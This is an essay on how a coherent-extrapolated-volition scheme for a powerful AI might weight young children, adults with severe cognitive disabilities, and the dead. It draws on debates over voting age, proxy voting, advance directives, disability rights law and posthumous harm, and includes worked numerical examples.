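Arbital gives four reasons for including very young children, although they cannot help or oppose the project. Ignoring powerless people who are alive seems more inconsiderate than ignoring the dead. The children will live in the future that the AI shapes. Their relatives might take offence if the AI left them out. And "everyone alive" is a simpler group to agree on than one with an age limit.

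The second reason is the most substantial because it concerns the children themselves, and it would also apply to people not yet born. The third gives little reason to include an orphan. None of the four directly determines how much a child should count, and a scheme that gave each child half a share would still include orphans. But parents would probably object to half shares too, and people could argue about the right fraction as easily as about the right age.

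### What survives from the voting-age debate

Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025), in *Give Parents the Vote*, say that the only standard reason for denying children the vote is that they are not competent to use it, because their judgement is immature, they know little, and they often misjudge their own interests. They compare a child to an adult in a temporary coma, who cannot vote but is still a citizen. They also argue that if a magic pill could give children the maturity, understanding and experience of much older people for a few hours on election day, we would have little reason to stop them voting. Extrapolation is supposed to do roughly what the pill does, so the argument from competence loses most of its force in a CEV.

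The same change removes a puzzle about adults. *Disenfranchisement and the Capacity/Equality Puzzle* (2020) describes a theory of voting as apparently able to do only two of three things: base the vote on political equality, exclude children because they lack capacity, and include every adult. The paper tries to solve the puzzle with a more complex egalitarian case for excluding children. The designers of a CEV can drop the exclusion for lack of capacity and keep the other two.

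Some arguments for lowering the voting age also become unnecessary. People who want to lower it to 13 or 14 point out that many children of that age have complex political opinions. That matters in an election, but much less if an AI works out what they would think after decades of reflection. David Runciman, a political theorist who would give the vote to six-year-olds, argues that ageing electorates are biased against the young. His argument still applies to the extent that older people would favour themselves even after reflection.

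López-Guerra (2014), in *Democracy and disenfranchisement*, argues that countries with universal suffrage cannot justify excluding all minors. He rejects the defense that the exclusion is fair because everybody goes through it and it ends, since unjust treatment does not become just by being universal and temporary. That defense is unavailable in a CEV if the AI makes one lasting decision, because an excluded child of eight would never be included later. However, López-Guerra's appeal to fairness concerns minors who have the capacity to vote, so extending it to infants requires a further argument.

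The Loop's *Why democracies need children's suffrage* puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to exclude children from voting. The same burden applies to excluding them from a CEV, where it is harder to meet because the argument from competence is not available.

Kleinfeld and Sachs add that people can have a claim to be counted even if counting them changes nothing. Suppose a software fault deletes the ballot of everyone whose Social Security number ends in four. This removes a random tenth of voters, so the results hardly change, but those voters can still demand a repair. If a CEV is partly a way of giving people a say, children have a similar claim even if adults would look after them perfectly. Someone who values a CEV only for its results need not accept this.

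Leaving children out might also change the results. Baum gives the example that younger people tend to be more accepting of gay, bisexual and transgender people. If older people would come to agree once they knew more, extrapolating only adults would give the same result. But if each generation's attitudes come from how it grew up, and would not change on reflection, the result depends on which generations the AI includes.

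### The adult a child becomes

The magic pill could give everyone the same facts, but experience comes from a particular life. Thirty years in a monastery would produce a different voter from thirty years on a trading floor. Fred, the hunter-gatherer, lacks a great deal of knowledge, but he already has values that the AI can use to work out how he would respond to that knowledge. A four-year-old has far fewer, so the AI has to supply some of the values it is trying to discover.

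Yudkowsky describes extrapolation as approximating changes such as letting someone grow up for another fifty years and then seeing what she thinks. But he does not say who would raise an extrapolated child.

Suppose the AI wants to know whether Mia, who is four, would favour letting people redesign their own minds. There is an 80% chance that she will favour it if her parents bring her up, and a 30% chance if her grandparents do. An AI that assumes the first upbringing will count her average support as 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in favour, and one that assumes the second will count it as 0.4 against. The assumed upbringing therefore determines which side she counts towards, while changing her nominal weight only changes how much she counts.

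If the AI thinks the two upbringings equally likely, Mia has a 55% chance of being in favour, and her average support is only 0.1. Suppose a quarter of the population are children like her and every adult has an average support of 0.8 for one side or the other. The children then have 25% of the nominal weight but only about 4% of the effective weight on this question. This need not be unfair, because if Mia really could go either way, the AI is not ignoring a settled view of hers. But other people largely control which way she goes, so whoever chooses her upbringing influences what her share will support.

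Other questions would produce much less spread. Almost any upbringing would produce an adult who was glad that nobody had let her starve at five, so children's volitions would have nearly their full effect on that question. Yudkowsky also wants spread to weaken a "yes" more than a "no". Under his rules, children's shares would help a lot to prevent disasters but would have little effect on which attractive future was chosen.

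The AI could assume whatever upbringing each child would probably have had without it. Some children would have grown up with abuse or indoctrination, and the AI would build that into their volitions, so this option is less neutral than it looks. Assuming the best possible upbringing requires a standard for what is best, and ours may be poor. (Yudkowsky lists sending children to school among practices that later generations might consider crimes.) The AI could also ask the grown-up Mia which upbringing she preferred, but each possible Mia might be grateful for her own. The problem is milder for adults, though the order in which they hear arguments may still affect their conclusions, and a fourteen-year-old is somewhere in between.

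### Who uses a child's share

Designers could have the AI extrapolate each child directly, let parents act as proxies, hold the child's share in trust until she grows up, or give her no share and rely on adults to care about her. For example, a village might consist of two parents, their four young children and five childless neighbours. The AI has to decide whether to leave the Moon as it is or cover it with cities. The parents want it left alone and the neighbours want cities, all equally strongly. Each child has a 90% chance of agreeing with her parents if they bring her up, and a 50% chance if the whole village does.

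| | Leave the Moon alone | Build cities |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolate the children, brought up by their parents | 5.2 | 5 |
| Extrapolate the children, brought up by the village | 2 | 5 |
| Parents as proxies | 6 | 5 |
| Shares held in trust | 2, with 4 still to come | 5 |
| No shares for children | 2 | 5 |

With parents as proxies, each parent in a couple with four children controls three shares, her own and two of the children's. In elections this is called Demeny voting, after the demographer Paul Demeny, who supported it in 1986. The French National Assembly had almost adopted it in the 1920s. The German parliament rejected versions of it in 2003 and 2008, and people have also proposed it in Sweden, Hungary and Japan. Kleinfeld and Sachs want American states to adopt it. Two parents with one child would cast one and a half votes each.

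Their best argument is that voting undercounts children. Parents already think about their children when they vote, but each parent has only one vote, so a couple with four children has no more power than a couple with none. A CEV has the same problem if its scale gives every adult the same total. On the range scale, for example, a mother's concern for herself and her four children has to fit between 0 and 1, and so does a neighbour's concern for himself alone.

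Kleinfeld and Sachs's reasons for choosing parents as proxies apply less well to a CEV. Parents know their children intimately, but an AI that could model a child's mind would know her better. Parents also love their children, which still matters, but that love could guide a child's upbringing without giving her parents extra influence over what happens to the Moon. Kleinfeld and Sachs rely most on the authority parents already have to decide what a child's interests are. They reject a proxy who would merely guess which candidate the child might support in the future, and a CEV would make a similar guess about her volition. But parental authority normally ends when the child grows up, whereas a CEV might bind her for life.

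Fishkin, in *It Takes a Village . . . But Let the Teenagers Vote*, objects that voting, unlike choosing a child's medical treatment, is a way for a community to make collective choices, and that each voter should have an equal vote and use it for the good of everyone. This objection is even stronger in a CEV. What happens to the Moon, for example, is not a child's private business, and extrapolating the parents would not stop their opinion of it from counting three times.

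There is some evidence that parents given their children's votes would not simply use them as extra votes for what they themselves wanted. In Japanese surveys by Reiko Aoki and Rhema Vaithianathan, a considerable share of respondents said they would cast a child's vote differently from their own. But *Give Young Adults the Vote* (Stephanopoulos 2025) argues that American parents are on average more conservative than their children, and proposes giving the children's votes to young adults instead. In an area with 150 children and 100 voters aged 18 to 29, each of those voters would have 2.5 votes. This argument depends on surveys of what teenagers think now, so it does not apply as it stands to what they would want after extrapolation. The AI could still learn something about how children would turn out from people who had recently grown up, as long as upbringings were not changing quickly.

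Demeny voting also rewards people for having children. That appeals to supporters who worry about falling birth rates, as *Give children the right to vote?* (Micah, 2003) reported of the German campaign. Using Demeny voting in a CEV would let people gain influence by having more children before the AI ran.

If children's shares are held in trust, the AI doesn't have to guess how they will be brought up. The neighbours lead by 5 to 2, but four children could still change the result, so the AI waits until they are old enough to decide. The childhood studies scholar John Wall has suggested a similar system for elections, with a parent casting the child's vote until the child claims it. A trust also fits Yudkowsky's advice to leave options open where humanity's future course is unpredictable. He guesses that people would want a CEV to provide "emergency first aid" and then let them grow up enough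 to vote directly.

But waiting favors the parents, who get the untouched Moon they wanted for as long as the AI waits, perhaps 18 years. Everyone in the village also knows that the children will decide the matter, so both sides have a reason to try to influence them. The AI would have to protect the children from this without choosing their opinions for them.

Giving children no share means relying on adults to protect their interests. Kleinfeld and Sachs think the pandemic showed how badly this can go. American schools stayed closed after bars and restaurants had reopened, even when it was clear that the closures were harming children. Stephanopoulos agrees that children's lack of votes was probably part of the reason. Extrapolation would correct adults who had misjudged the risks, but not necessarily those who, on reflection, still cared more about their own convenience. Baum expects parents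 to look after their children's interests, and often they would, but the parents in the village are outvoted however much they care. In their rejoinder, *What Is Voting For?*, Kleinfeld and Sachs note that they, Fishkin and Stephanopoulos all think it is wrong to leave children unrepresented, although they disagree about the remedy.

The most defensible arrangement is probably to give each child a full share and use it immediately on questions where almost any decent upbringing would lead her to the same view. The AI could hold the rest of her influence in trust. Her parents would still make the ordinary decisions about her life, but they would not get her say in what happens to the Moon. This works less well when a contested decision is permanent and cannot wait 18 years, because the AI would have to average over the adults she might become, and her share might then have little effect.

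## People with severe cognitive disabilities

Suppose Nora is 40, has had a profound intellectual disability since birth and does not speak. She adores her sister, loves one piece of music and hates it when strangers move her. The AI could hold a child's share in trust until the child grew up, but waiting would not reveal what Nora thinks about building cities on the Moon.

Tom is 60 and had a severe brain injury when he was 25. Margo has Alzheimer's disease. Nora has never made her own medical decisions. All three may be unable to explain what they want, but the AI has different evidence about each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* separates patients who could once make their own medical decisions from patients who never could. For those who once could, the law prefers substituted judgement, in which a surrogate uses the patient's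 past decisions and values to work out what she would have chosen. Nora's surrogate has no such decisions to draw on, so has to go by her best interests.

Best interests can still be personal. As the same entry points out, someone who cannot make a complicated medical decision may still have the starting points for one, such as wanting to go on painting when only one treatment would allow it. An AI that had watched Nora closely might know a great deal about what matters to her. It should also expect outsiders to underestimate people like her. In Crooked Timber's *More untimely stuff about disability* (2008), a father describes a five-year running conversation about the film *Babe* with his son Jamie, who has Down syndrome, in which they discussed whether it is right to eat animals and why people eat some kinds and not others.

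### Whether the extrapolated person is still Nora

Yudkowsky mentions people with severe cognitive disabilities only briefly. He asks about "brain-damage cases" and people with Alzheimer's alongside infants, and suspects that they too might not want what the majority would call rescue. If humanity required everyone to grow into an agreed range of starting minds, a child would mostly just have to grow up, but a disabled adult could have her mind altered because other people wanted it. In the same passage he also mentions "infants and autistics" together. Yet many autistic adults can explain why they don't want to be rescued from being autistic, and a majority that drew the range carelessly would overrule them.

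Even if the AI alters no one, it has to decide what extrapolating Nora means. It can present its model of Fred with new facts and arguments. Before it could do the same with its model of Nora, it would have to give that model a language, an understanding of her own past and future, and then years of experience. The resulting model might express firm opinions about the Moon, but it is unclear why those opinions should count as Nora's.

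McMahan gives a reason to doubt that they should. His discount for weak psychological connection to one's future self also applies to people he calls "radically cognitively limited", who are conscious but whose capacities and potential are no higher than those of the most psychologically developed animals. Gaining typical adult capacities would weaken that connection as much as a severe decline does. He concludes that such a person never has a strong interest of her own in gaining them, and admits that this is highly counterintuitive.

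McMahan tries to explain why enhancement still seems so desirable by comparing it with a choice about conceiving a child. Suppose any child a woman conceived now would have a severe cognitive disability, but a different child conceived some months later would not. Most people think she has a strong reason to wait, although waiting would not make either child better off. He calls this reason impersonal because it concerns which life gets lived rather than what is good for a particular individual, and he thinks the reason to enhance someone is mainly impersonal too. If he is right, then even if the adviser were delighted with her new mind, that need not show that Nora wanted it, so the AI should not use Nora's share to support enhancement as though she had asked for it.

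Imagining that Nora had never been disabled does not solve the problem. McMahan (1996) observes that when an act causes a congenital cognitive disability, a different individual would usually have existed if the act had not occurred. So asking what Nora would have wanted if she had been born without her disability may be asking about someone else.

Yudkowsky's distance measure offers some protection here. Nora could not understand her adviser's reasons, so the adviser's volition is distant from hers. Under Yudkowsky's rules, distance, like spread, weakens a "yes" more than a "no". In his example, our remote future selves will probably place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp. The AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake for their sake, but it should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecake. Similarly, Nora's adviser could warn against things that would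 harm her but could seldom use her share to promote grand plans.

Relying only on Nora's present likes and fears would also serve her badly. Suppose she has toothache and is terrified of the dentist. If the AI knows that one frightening hour would end months of pain, it can act on her wish for the pain to stop, much as someone who wants to help Fred gives him the box with the diamond. The AI needs knowledge that Nora lacks, but it doesn't have to imagine her as a different person. Some corrections go a little further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person may be unable to realise that something she values would destroy much else she values, and that a surrogate should then protect the other things.

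A defender of full extrapolation could object that this is unequal treatment, because everyone else gets a wise adviser and Nora gets only a better-informed version of her present wishes. The objection would be stronger if Nora were going to become that adviser. A four-year-old will normally grow into one of the adults whose views the AI is trying to predict, but Nora will never become her adviser unless the AI changes her. The AI could also construct many different advisers for her by supplying different temperaments and experiences. They might divide evenly over the Moon while nearly all agreeing that Nora should stay close to her sister. It therefore seems best for the AI to correct her mistakes about facts and consequences, take her attachments as they are, and treat her as neutral on questions that do not affect them.

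### Margo's earlier and present wishes

When a person has dementia, the AI may have plenty of evidence for two conflicting sets of wishes. Dworkin (1986) writes that we can consider a person with dementia as she is now, or in light of her whole life, of which dementia is the last stage. In *Life's Dominion* (1993) he discusses Margo, who is cheerful and sociable despite her Alzheimer's. He supposes that, while still competent, she signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed the disease, and that she now has pneumonia, which will probably kill her without antibiotics.

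Dworkin would honour the directive. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as having pleasant afternoons, from critical interests, which rest on a person's judgement about what makes her life good. He holds that critical interests matter more, and that fulfilling them can benefit someone who no longer understands or appreciates it. He also believes that Margo can no longer form critical interests, so her earlier ones still apply. He thinks respecting her autonomy also means honouring the directive, because only the earlier Margo could govern her life by her own convictions.

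The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and participate in her life. In later slides titled *Advance Care Planning*, Dresser adds that people signing such directives face barriers to an informed choice and are poor at predicting how good life with dementia will be. She also warns of discrimination against the later self.

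In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska disputes Dworkin's belief that patients like Margo can no longer form critical interests. Her argument depends on separating the ability to hold values from the ability to work out how to act on them, which Dworkin combines. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may still care deeply about her family, or believe she should help other people, but be too confused to do much about it. Jaworska thinks the woman's values should still guide her care, and that a surrogate should help her put them into practice.

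In *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, Hawkins (2014) goes further and denies that past desires help determine what is good for someone now. Her example is Rupina, who signed a directive like Margo's but now enjoys her life and has told her caregivers that she is afraid of dying. Hawkins concludes that antibiotics would be best for Rupina. She leaves open whether respect for Rupina's earlier choice should prevail anyway, and stresses that many people with Alzheimer's are often frightened or anxious. According to Walsh in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, philosophers have tended to favour the wishes a patient had at the onset of the disease, while clinical practice favours the wishes the patient expresses later.

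A CEV would have to turn this dispute into a rule about who controls a single share, because giving the earlier and the present Margo a share each would double her influence just because she fell ill. Dworkin's view would give the earlier Margo control of the whole share. Jaworska's would give the present Margo control of at least the part concerning her own life, for as long as she could value anything. Dresser's would let the earlier wishes stand except where they threatened a life that Margo was enjoying.

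Splitting Margo's share equally between her earlier and present selves works badly. If the earlier Margo's wish to refuse antibiotics and the present Margo's wish to live are equally strong, her total support for treatment is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so she has no say on the question that affects her most. It would be better to divide her share by subject. The AI could use any settled views the earlier Margo had about the Moon, since the present Margo neither shares nor rejects them. The present Margo's wishes would decide what happens to her now. Dworkin would rightly object that this abandons the earlier Margo on the matter she cared about most, but the present Margo would be the one afraid of dying.

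Extrapolation changes the dispute because the AI would consult a version of Margo who knew more and thought faster, not just Margo as she was or is. If that meant undoing the effects of Alzheimer's, the extrapolated Margo would probably recover her old values, which seems to favour Dworkin. But she would also know what her life with dementia had been like, which she could not have known when she signed the directive. She might decide that it had been better than she feared and withdraw her refusal. She also has a better claim to speak for Margo than the adviser has to speak for Nora, because extrapolation would restore abilities and convictions that Margo once had. And Margo might never have meant her directive to apply if the AI could cure the disease.

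If Tom's injury had left him permanently unconscious, he would have no present wishes that could conflict with his earlier ones. But if he has lived for 35 years with new habits and friendships, it is odd to let his 25-year-old self decide for him. The AI would also have to guess the wishes of a man who never existed, Tom at 60 without the injury. Even Dworkin's advice to consider a person's whole life favours the past less here, because most of Tom's life has come after the injury.

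Sharing one person's weight between two sources of wishes also helps with Bostrom's question about split-brain patients, who usually have no severe cognitive disability. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy have sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the brain's hemispheres. When Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga showed such patients a picture on their left, which only the right hemisphere could process, the patients often said they had seen nothing. Yet their left hand, which the right hemisphere largely controls, could pick out the matching object. This suggests that each patient had two minds. However, *Split Brain* (2017), by Yair Pinto and colleagues, describes tests of two patients who could report objects anywhere in view, in words or with either hand, but could not compare objects across the two sides. Pinto and colleagues inferred that the patients'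 perception was divided but their consciousness was not.

The designers can set a weight without settling this. If each hemisphere got a full share, people could double their influence by having the operation. Giving each hemisphere half a share keeps the total at one. If the hemispheres want the same things, as they presumably would on most large questions after a lifetime together, the result is the same as for anyone else.

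### Surrogates who vote

Some philosophers want people like Nora to have a vote in ordinary elections. In *The capabilities of people with cognitive disabilities* (2009), Martha Nussbaum argues that equal respect requires equal rights to vote and to serve on juries. If someone cannot form or communicate a view about the candidates, Nussbaum would have a guardian vote on their behalf and in their interests. Without such a vote, she says, these people do not count, because nobody weighs their interests.

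Wasserman and McMahan, in *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, reply that Nussbaum relies on human dignity without explaining what it is or why it matters. If surrogates are meant to protect interests, animals have interests too, and wolves would have benefited from surrogates who voted against a politician who supported shooting them from helicopters. If surrogates are meant to affirm equal status, a 12-year-old seems to have at least as strong a claim to one as an adult with a profound disability. Yet we don't think denying children the vote insults their dignity, so Wasserman and McMahan conclude that dignity alone does not give someone a right to vote.

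Wasserman and McMahan also argue that a surrogate's vote would not be the person's own. Voters are free to vote foolishly, but a guardian has to protect Nora's interests and so may not cast a foolish vote for her. Nussbaum fears that any reason for excluding Nora would also exclude badly informed or deferential voters. Wasserman and McMahan answer that those voters vote badly, whereas someone who cannot make a decision even with help cannot vote at all. The philosophers Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers compare a trustee who helps someone form an idea of her own good to an artificial limb, because the trustee does part of her thinking for her. Wasserman and McMahan prefer to compare the trustee to a tailor, because a suit is the tailor's work however closely it fits the wearer.

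Brighouse and Fleurbaey take a middle position that suits a CEV better. They would give trustees to citizens who cannot assess their own interests, but they describe this as excluding those citizens from the vote to protect them. Nora's share could work this way without anyone pretending that she had reached a verdict. The comparison with children does not undermine this approach, because there is a good case for giving children shares too. The comparison with animals is harder to answer. If shares depend only on having interests, there is no reason to exclude other species, so designers who exclude them need another reason, such as the risk of giving animals most of the weight.

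A trustee, or an AI acting as one, should also be limited to using Nora's share where her interests give some guidance. Nussbaum accepts that a surrogate on a jury would have to use her own judgement. Nora's sister would have to do the same if she were deciding what Nora thinks about the Moon, and she would then in effect have two shares, as parents do when they act as proxies.

Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, objects to comparing people like Nora with animals at all. Singer had written about Ashley, a girl with severe intellectual disabilities whose parents chose hormone treatment and surgery to keep her body childlike. Kittay and Kittay replied in *Whose Convenience?* that philosophers have turned rationality into "a single yardstick" for every creature. Eva Kittay has also argued that belonging to the human species matters because people share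 a form of life, including hopes, fears and ways of knowing one another. Wasserman and McMahan answer that if everyone with a profound disability can take part in this form of life with help, taking part requires so little that many domesticated animals could probably do it too.

Kittay's objection is most convincing against weighting people by their reasoning ability, and the views that assign degrees of moral status raise the same worry. It also applies to the adviser, since replacing Nora with someone who thinks faster assumes that Nora's own way of living has little to contribute. Kittay (2020) adds in *The ethics of care* that dependence is part of every human life and that people without disabilities are only "temporarily abled". This is a good reason to include Nora's relationships in any account of what she wants, but the AI could know that she belongs among us without knowing what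 she would choose for a distant galaxy.

### The UN disability convention

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, comes close to Nussbaum's conclusion. Article 12 recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires states to give them the support they need to exercise it. Article 29 guarantees their right to vote and allows a person of their choice to help them vote at their request, but it does not provide for a surrogate who votes without instructions.

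The committee that monitors the convention reads both articles strictly. Its *General Comment No. 1* (2014) holds that a person's decision-making ability cannot justify taking away her vote. It also calls on states to replace decisions made in an adult's "best interests" with support that follows her will and preferences. If others cannot determine what these are despite real effort, they should act on the best interpretation of them. This is close to working from Nora's present attachments, so the committee would have little reason to trust an adviser who overrules them.

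National laws often fall short of this. *The Democratic Life of the Union* (Butora, Stein and Lord, 2014) cites a 2001 comparison in which 56 of 60 countries restricted voting on the basis of disability. The European Economic and Social Committee estimated in 2019 that such rules kept about 800,000 people in 16 EU countries from voting in that year's European elections. Spain ended such an exclusion in 2018, restoring the vote to about 100,000 people, and Germany's constitutional court struck down a similar one in 2019. Most American states still have laws that disenfranchise people said to lack "mental capacity", according to *A New Approach to Disability, "Mental Incapacity," and the Right to Vote*. The National Disability Rights Network's *Primer on Voting Rights of Individuals Subject to Guardianship* (2023) argues that such laws may be unconstitutional if they are not narrowly tailored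 or if they deny people notice and a hearing.

Not all courts have accepted the UN committee's reading, which rules out even individual tests. In *Kiss v. Hungary* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against taking the vote from people under guardianship without assessing them individually. But in *Caamaño Valle v. Spain* (2021), it accepted the exclusion of a woman whom the Spanish courts had assessed. Part of the committee's case is easy to accept, because some people need only practical help. *Supported Voting* (2021) describes how stigma or a lack of adjustments keeps people from voting, including some who have trouble reading or have severe anxiety. But someone who cannot form any view about an election needs something other than help with the ballot, and the same is true of Nora and the Moon.

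### When an equal share makes a difference

If the AI gives Nora a weight of 1 but can find no preference of hers about the Moon, she adds nothing to the total, just as if her weight were 0. Wasserman and McMahan suspect that keeping someone on a jury roll when she cannot serve is at most a symbolic gesture, and Nora's equal weight is also at most symbolic on questions like this one. Inventing an opinion for her would not change that, because the influence would belong to whoever invented it.

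Nora's weight matters much more when the AI can tell what is at stake for her. Suppose a population of 1,000 includes five people like her, and the AI is considering whether machines should take over all care work. On a scale from 0 to 1, each of the other 995 would gain 0.004 from slightly lower costs. The five would lose the people they are most attached to, a loss of 1 each. With equal weights, their total loss of 5 outweighs the others' total gain of 3.98. If the five had half a share each, their loss would count as only 2.5 and the others would prevail. If they had no shares, they would depend entirely on other people's concern for them. Even equal weights would not protect them if each of the others gained 0.01, for a total of 9.95.

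## The dead

One of the five rival claimants in the comment on the Arbital article wanted equal weight for every human who has ever lived. That would give the dead most of the weight. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion humans had been born by 2022, and the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the number alive in July 2026 at 8.2 billion. If we add the births since 2022, the living make up about 7% of everyone ever born.

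These figures are rough, because there are no population data for more than 99% of the time humans have existed. The Population Reference Bureau starts with two people in 190,000 BCE and assumes 80 births a year per 1,000 people until 1 CE. A blog post, Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), disputes that birth rate, which implies an average lifespan of 10 to 12 years. It estimates about 66 billion births, which would mean that nearly 13% of all humans ever born are alive now. Its population figures for the time before 10,000 BCE are mostly guesswork generated by an AI model, but that period adds only about 3 billion births. Cohen (2014), in *Is the fraction of people ever born who are currently alive rising or falling?*, lists estimates from 20 billion, made in 1682, to more than 5 trillion. Cohen considers 50 to 150 billion plausible, and the living are a small minority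 anywhere in that range.

With equal weights, a small majority of the dead could therefore outweigh all the living. Suppose every living person wants something, the dead split 54 to 46 against it, and everyone's preference is equally strong. For every 100 people who have ever lived, the 7 living contribute 7 in favor and the 93 dead contribute a net 93 × 0.08 = 7.44 against, so the dead prevail.

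Random Lives reports that for most of history, perhaps half of all children died before the age of five. To extrapolate these children, the AI would have to invent an upbringing for each, as it would for a living four-year-old, but without knowing anything about the child. Even if it left out half of the dead for this reason, the rest would outnumber the living several times over.

### Why Yudkowsky leaves them out

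Arbital concedes that some of the usual reasons for leaving others out do not apply to the dead. Some of the dead contributed, including I. J. Good, a mathematician who died in 2009. In 1965 he described how a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". The article also says the extrapolated volitions of dead humans would probably be less alien than those of animals or extraterrestrials. It still leaves the dead out because "everyone alive" is a simple line to agree on. It argues that the living can later add someone like Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, if they decide on reflection that this would be fair, and that he can't object if they don't.

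Starting with the living keeps more options open. They could admit the dead later, but if the dead began with 93% of the weight, the living could not remove them without their agreement. Yudkowsky began with a collective procedure rather than an individual one for the same reason. However, to admit the dead, the living would have to vote to give up most of their own influence. They would be judges in their own case, much like AI builders who extrapolated only themselves and trusted that they would let everyone else in if that was right. Other people could object to what the builders did, but Szilard can't object to being left out, which makes excluding him safe without making it fair.

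Good's contribution gives him a claim to gratitude, and perhaps to more, but it is hard to base a rule on contributions. Counting only contributions to AI would include just a handful of scientists, while counting everything that helped to make the present world would include nearly everyone who ever raised a child or grew food, and the living would again be only 7% of the people counted.

Similarity between the dead's values and ours is a weaker reason to include them than it seems. If Good's considered wishes would match those of living people, adding him changes nothing, and if they would not, his values are less like ours than we thought. A better reason is that some of the dead left nobody to carry on their values. Most of the dead still influence a CEV through the people they raised and taught, but a people destroyed by conquest or disease may have no such heirs. A CEV of the living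 would then include the conquerors' descendants but reflect almost none of the values of the people they conquered.

### Whether anything can still be good or bad for them

The case for giving the dead a share for their own sake depends on whether they can still gain or lose anything. If only pleasure and pain affect how well a life goes, they cannot. But many philosophers think it is also bad for people when what they want doesn't happen, even if they never find out. Thomas Nagel gives the example of a man whose friends betray and ridicule him behind his back. He never learns of it or suffers from it, yet most of us would say his life has gone worse than he thinks.

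Joel Feinberg defended posthumous harm by arguing that if something can be bad for us without our noticing, it may not matter whether we are alive to notice. The natural objection, which Heathwood (2025) explains in *Posthumous Harm*, is that a man who never learns he was betrayed at least exists. Harm seems to need someone who suffers it, and after a death there is nobody left. The cause of a harm can occur when its victim does not exist, as when a company dumps toxic waste where a child will be born two years later. But the child exists by the time the waste makes him ill, and a dead person will never exist again.

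George Pitcher answers that the harm falls on the person while she is alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) illustrates this with a parent who wants her child to have a happy upbringing. If the child catches a devastating illness after the parent dies, it was already true during the parent's life that this wish would fail, and she was worse off then, though nobody could have known it. The illness makes this true of her earlier wish without changing the past. Other philosophers hold that such events are bad for the dead person but not at any particular time. Ernest Partridge rejects both views, arguing that nothing that happens after a death can alter a moment of the life. He still thinks we can wrong the dead without harming them, for instance by breaking a promise to them.

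Some philosophers add that our desires stop mattering once we no longer have them, and that the dead have none. Derek Parfit disagreed, pointing out that only some desires are conditional on our still having them later. Someone who plans to eat curry on Friday usually wants it only if she will still feel like curry then, so if she dies on Thursday, nobody fails her by cancelling the order. But she wants her daughter to be safe whether or not she is still alive to want it.

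Parfit's distinction would be difficult for an AI to apply. Suppose a farmer in 1800 wanted his village to keep its common land. He may have wanted this only because he expected to graze his own sheep there, in which case the wish lapsed when he died. Or he may have thought that villages should always have common land. He may never have considered which of these was his reason.

### From an interest to a say

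Even if Feinberg and Pitcher are right, it doesn't follow that the dead should help decide what happens next. Heathwood's list of acts that might wrongfully harm them includes defaming them, revealing their secrets, taking their organs against their wishes, publishing work they had held back, and ignoring their wills. Nearly everything on the list concerns the person's own body, name, work or property. We can respect such interests by keeping promises and enforcing wills, and no country lets the dead vote as well.

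People who favour weighting by stake should give the dead very little weight. The dead cannot go hungry or lose their homes, so they lack most of what normally makes up a stake. But 109 billion small stakes add up. Suppose that leaving every old burial ground undisturbed would make each living person worse off by 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that each dead person has a stake of 0.0001 in it. The dead's total is 10.9 million and the living's is 8.2 million, so the burial grounds would be left undisturbed. Anyone who finds this absurd has to deny that the dead have even that much at stake, or deny that their stakes belong in the sum.

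Szilard is a harder case because his wishes went beyond his own grave and reputation. He spent years campaigning to keep nuclear weapons from destroying humanity, and humanity's future is what a CEV would decide. If a living physicist's wish about the next thousand years counts in full, why should the same wish count for nothing once he has died? Yudkowsky would fully count a woman of 95 with a week to live, though she will hardly see that future either. Her case weakens the argument that the living should count and the dead should not because only the living must share the future with one another.

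I think the best reply is that a share in a CEV is partly a term of agreement among people who can help one another, obstruct one another and object. Szilard can no longer do these things, as the dying woman still can, which explains why he lacks a share even though we might owe him something. But anyone who includes infants for their own sake cannot give this reply, since infants cannot agree to terms. The reason for including infants has to be that they will live with the result.

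### Extrapolating from records

To extrapolate a living person, the AI might use what Yudkowsky calls a complete readout of her brain-state, or an approximate model of her mind. He said he had in mind a detailed model of each individual, rather than extending trends from data on current and historical humans. Nearly all of the dead can't be modeled in this way because their brains have decayed, and the AI would have to work from letters, court records, graves and the like.

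Most of the dead left no evidence of their opinions. Random Lives mentions a Chinese census of 2 CE that recorded 59,594,978 people. This may be the best population figure from the ancient world, but it isn't evidence of what any of them wanted. The people who did leave such evidence were mostly those who could write or who were important enough for others to write about. Yudkowsky, wondering how many people are kind, similarly notes that ordinary people's views seldom appear in the history books.

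An obvious remedy is to weight each dead person by how reliable the AI's model of him is. Suppose that, of 1,000 dead villagers, 10 were landowners who left diaries and 990 were labourers who left only a line each in a parish register. The AI estimates a 95% chance that each landowner would, on reflection, oppose common ownership of land, and a 55% chance that each labourer would support it.

| | Labourers, in favour | Landowners, against |
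|---|---|---|
| Average support per person | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Total without a discount | 99 | 9 |
| Reliability discount | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Total with the discount | 0.495 | 4.5 |

The labourers would win easily without the discount, but it lets 1% of the village outweigh everyone else because they owned paper. The discount also counts the same uncertainty twice, as an extra penalty for spread would.

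But if the discount were dropped and the dead given equal weight, the AI's assumptions about them would in practice have enormous influence. The AI's 55% is a guess about labourers in general, and it may come largely from what the landowners wrote about them. If the right figure is 45%, the labourers' 99 moves to the other side. Errors like this do not cancel out across a population, because the AI makes the same mistake about everyone. The AI would have even less evidence about people who lived before writing, yet a 54 to 46 split among all the dead would be enough to overrule the living.

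Designers could avoid this by having the AI treat a dead person as neutral wherever it lacks evidence about that specific person. That would keep the AI's guesses out of the total, but the diarists would then represent their whole era, and the illiterate dead would still have no say of their own.

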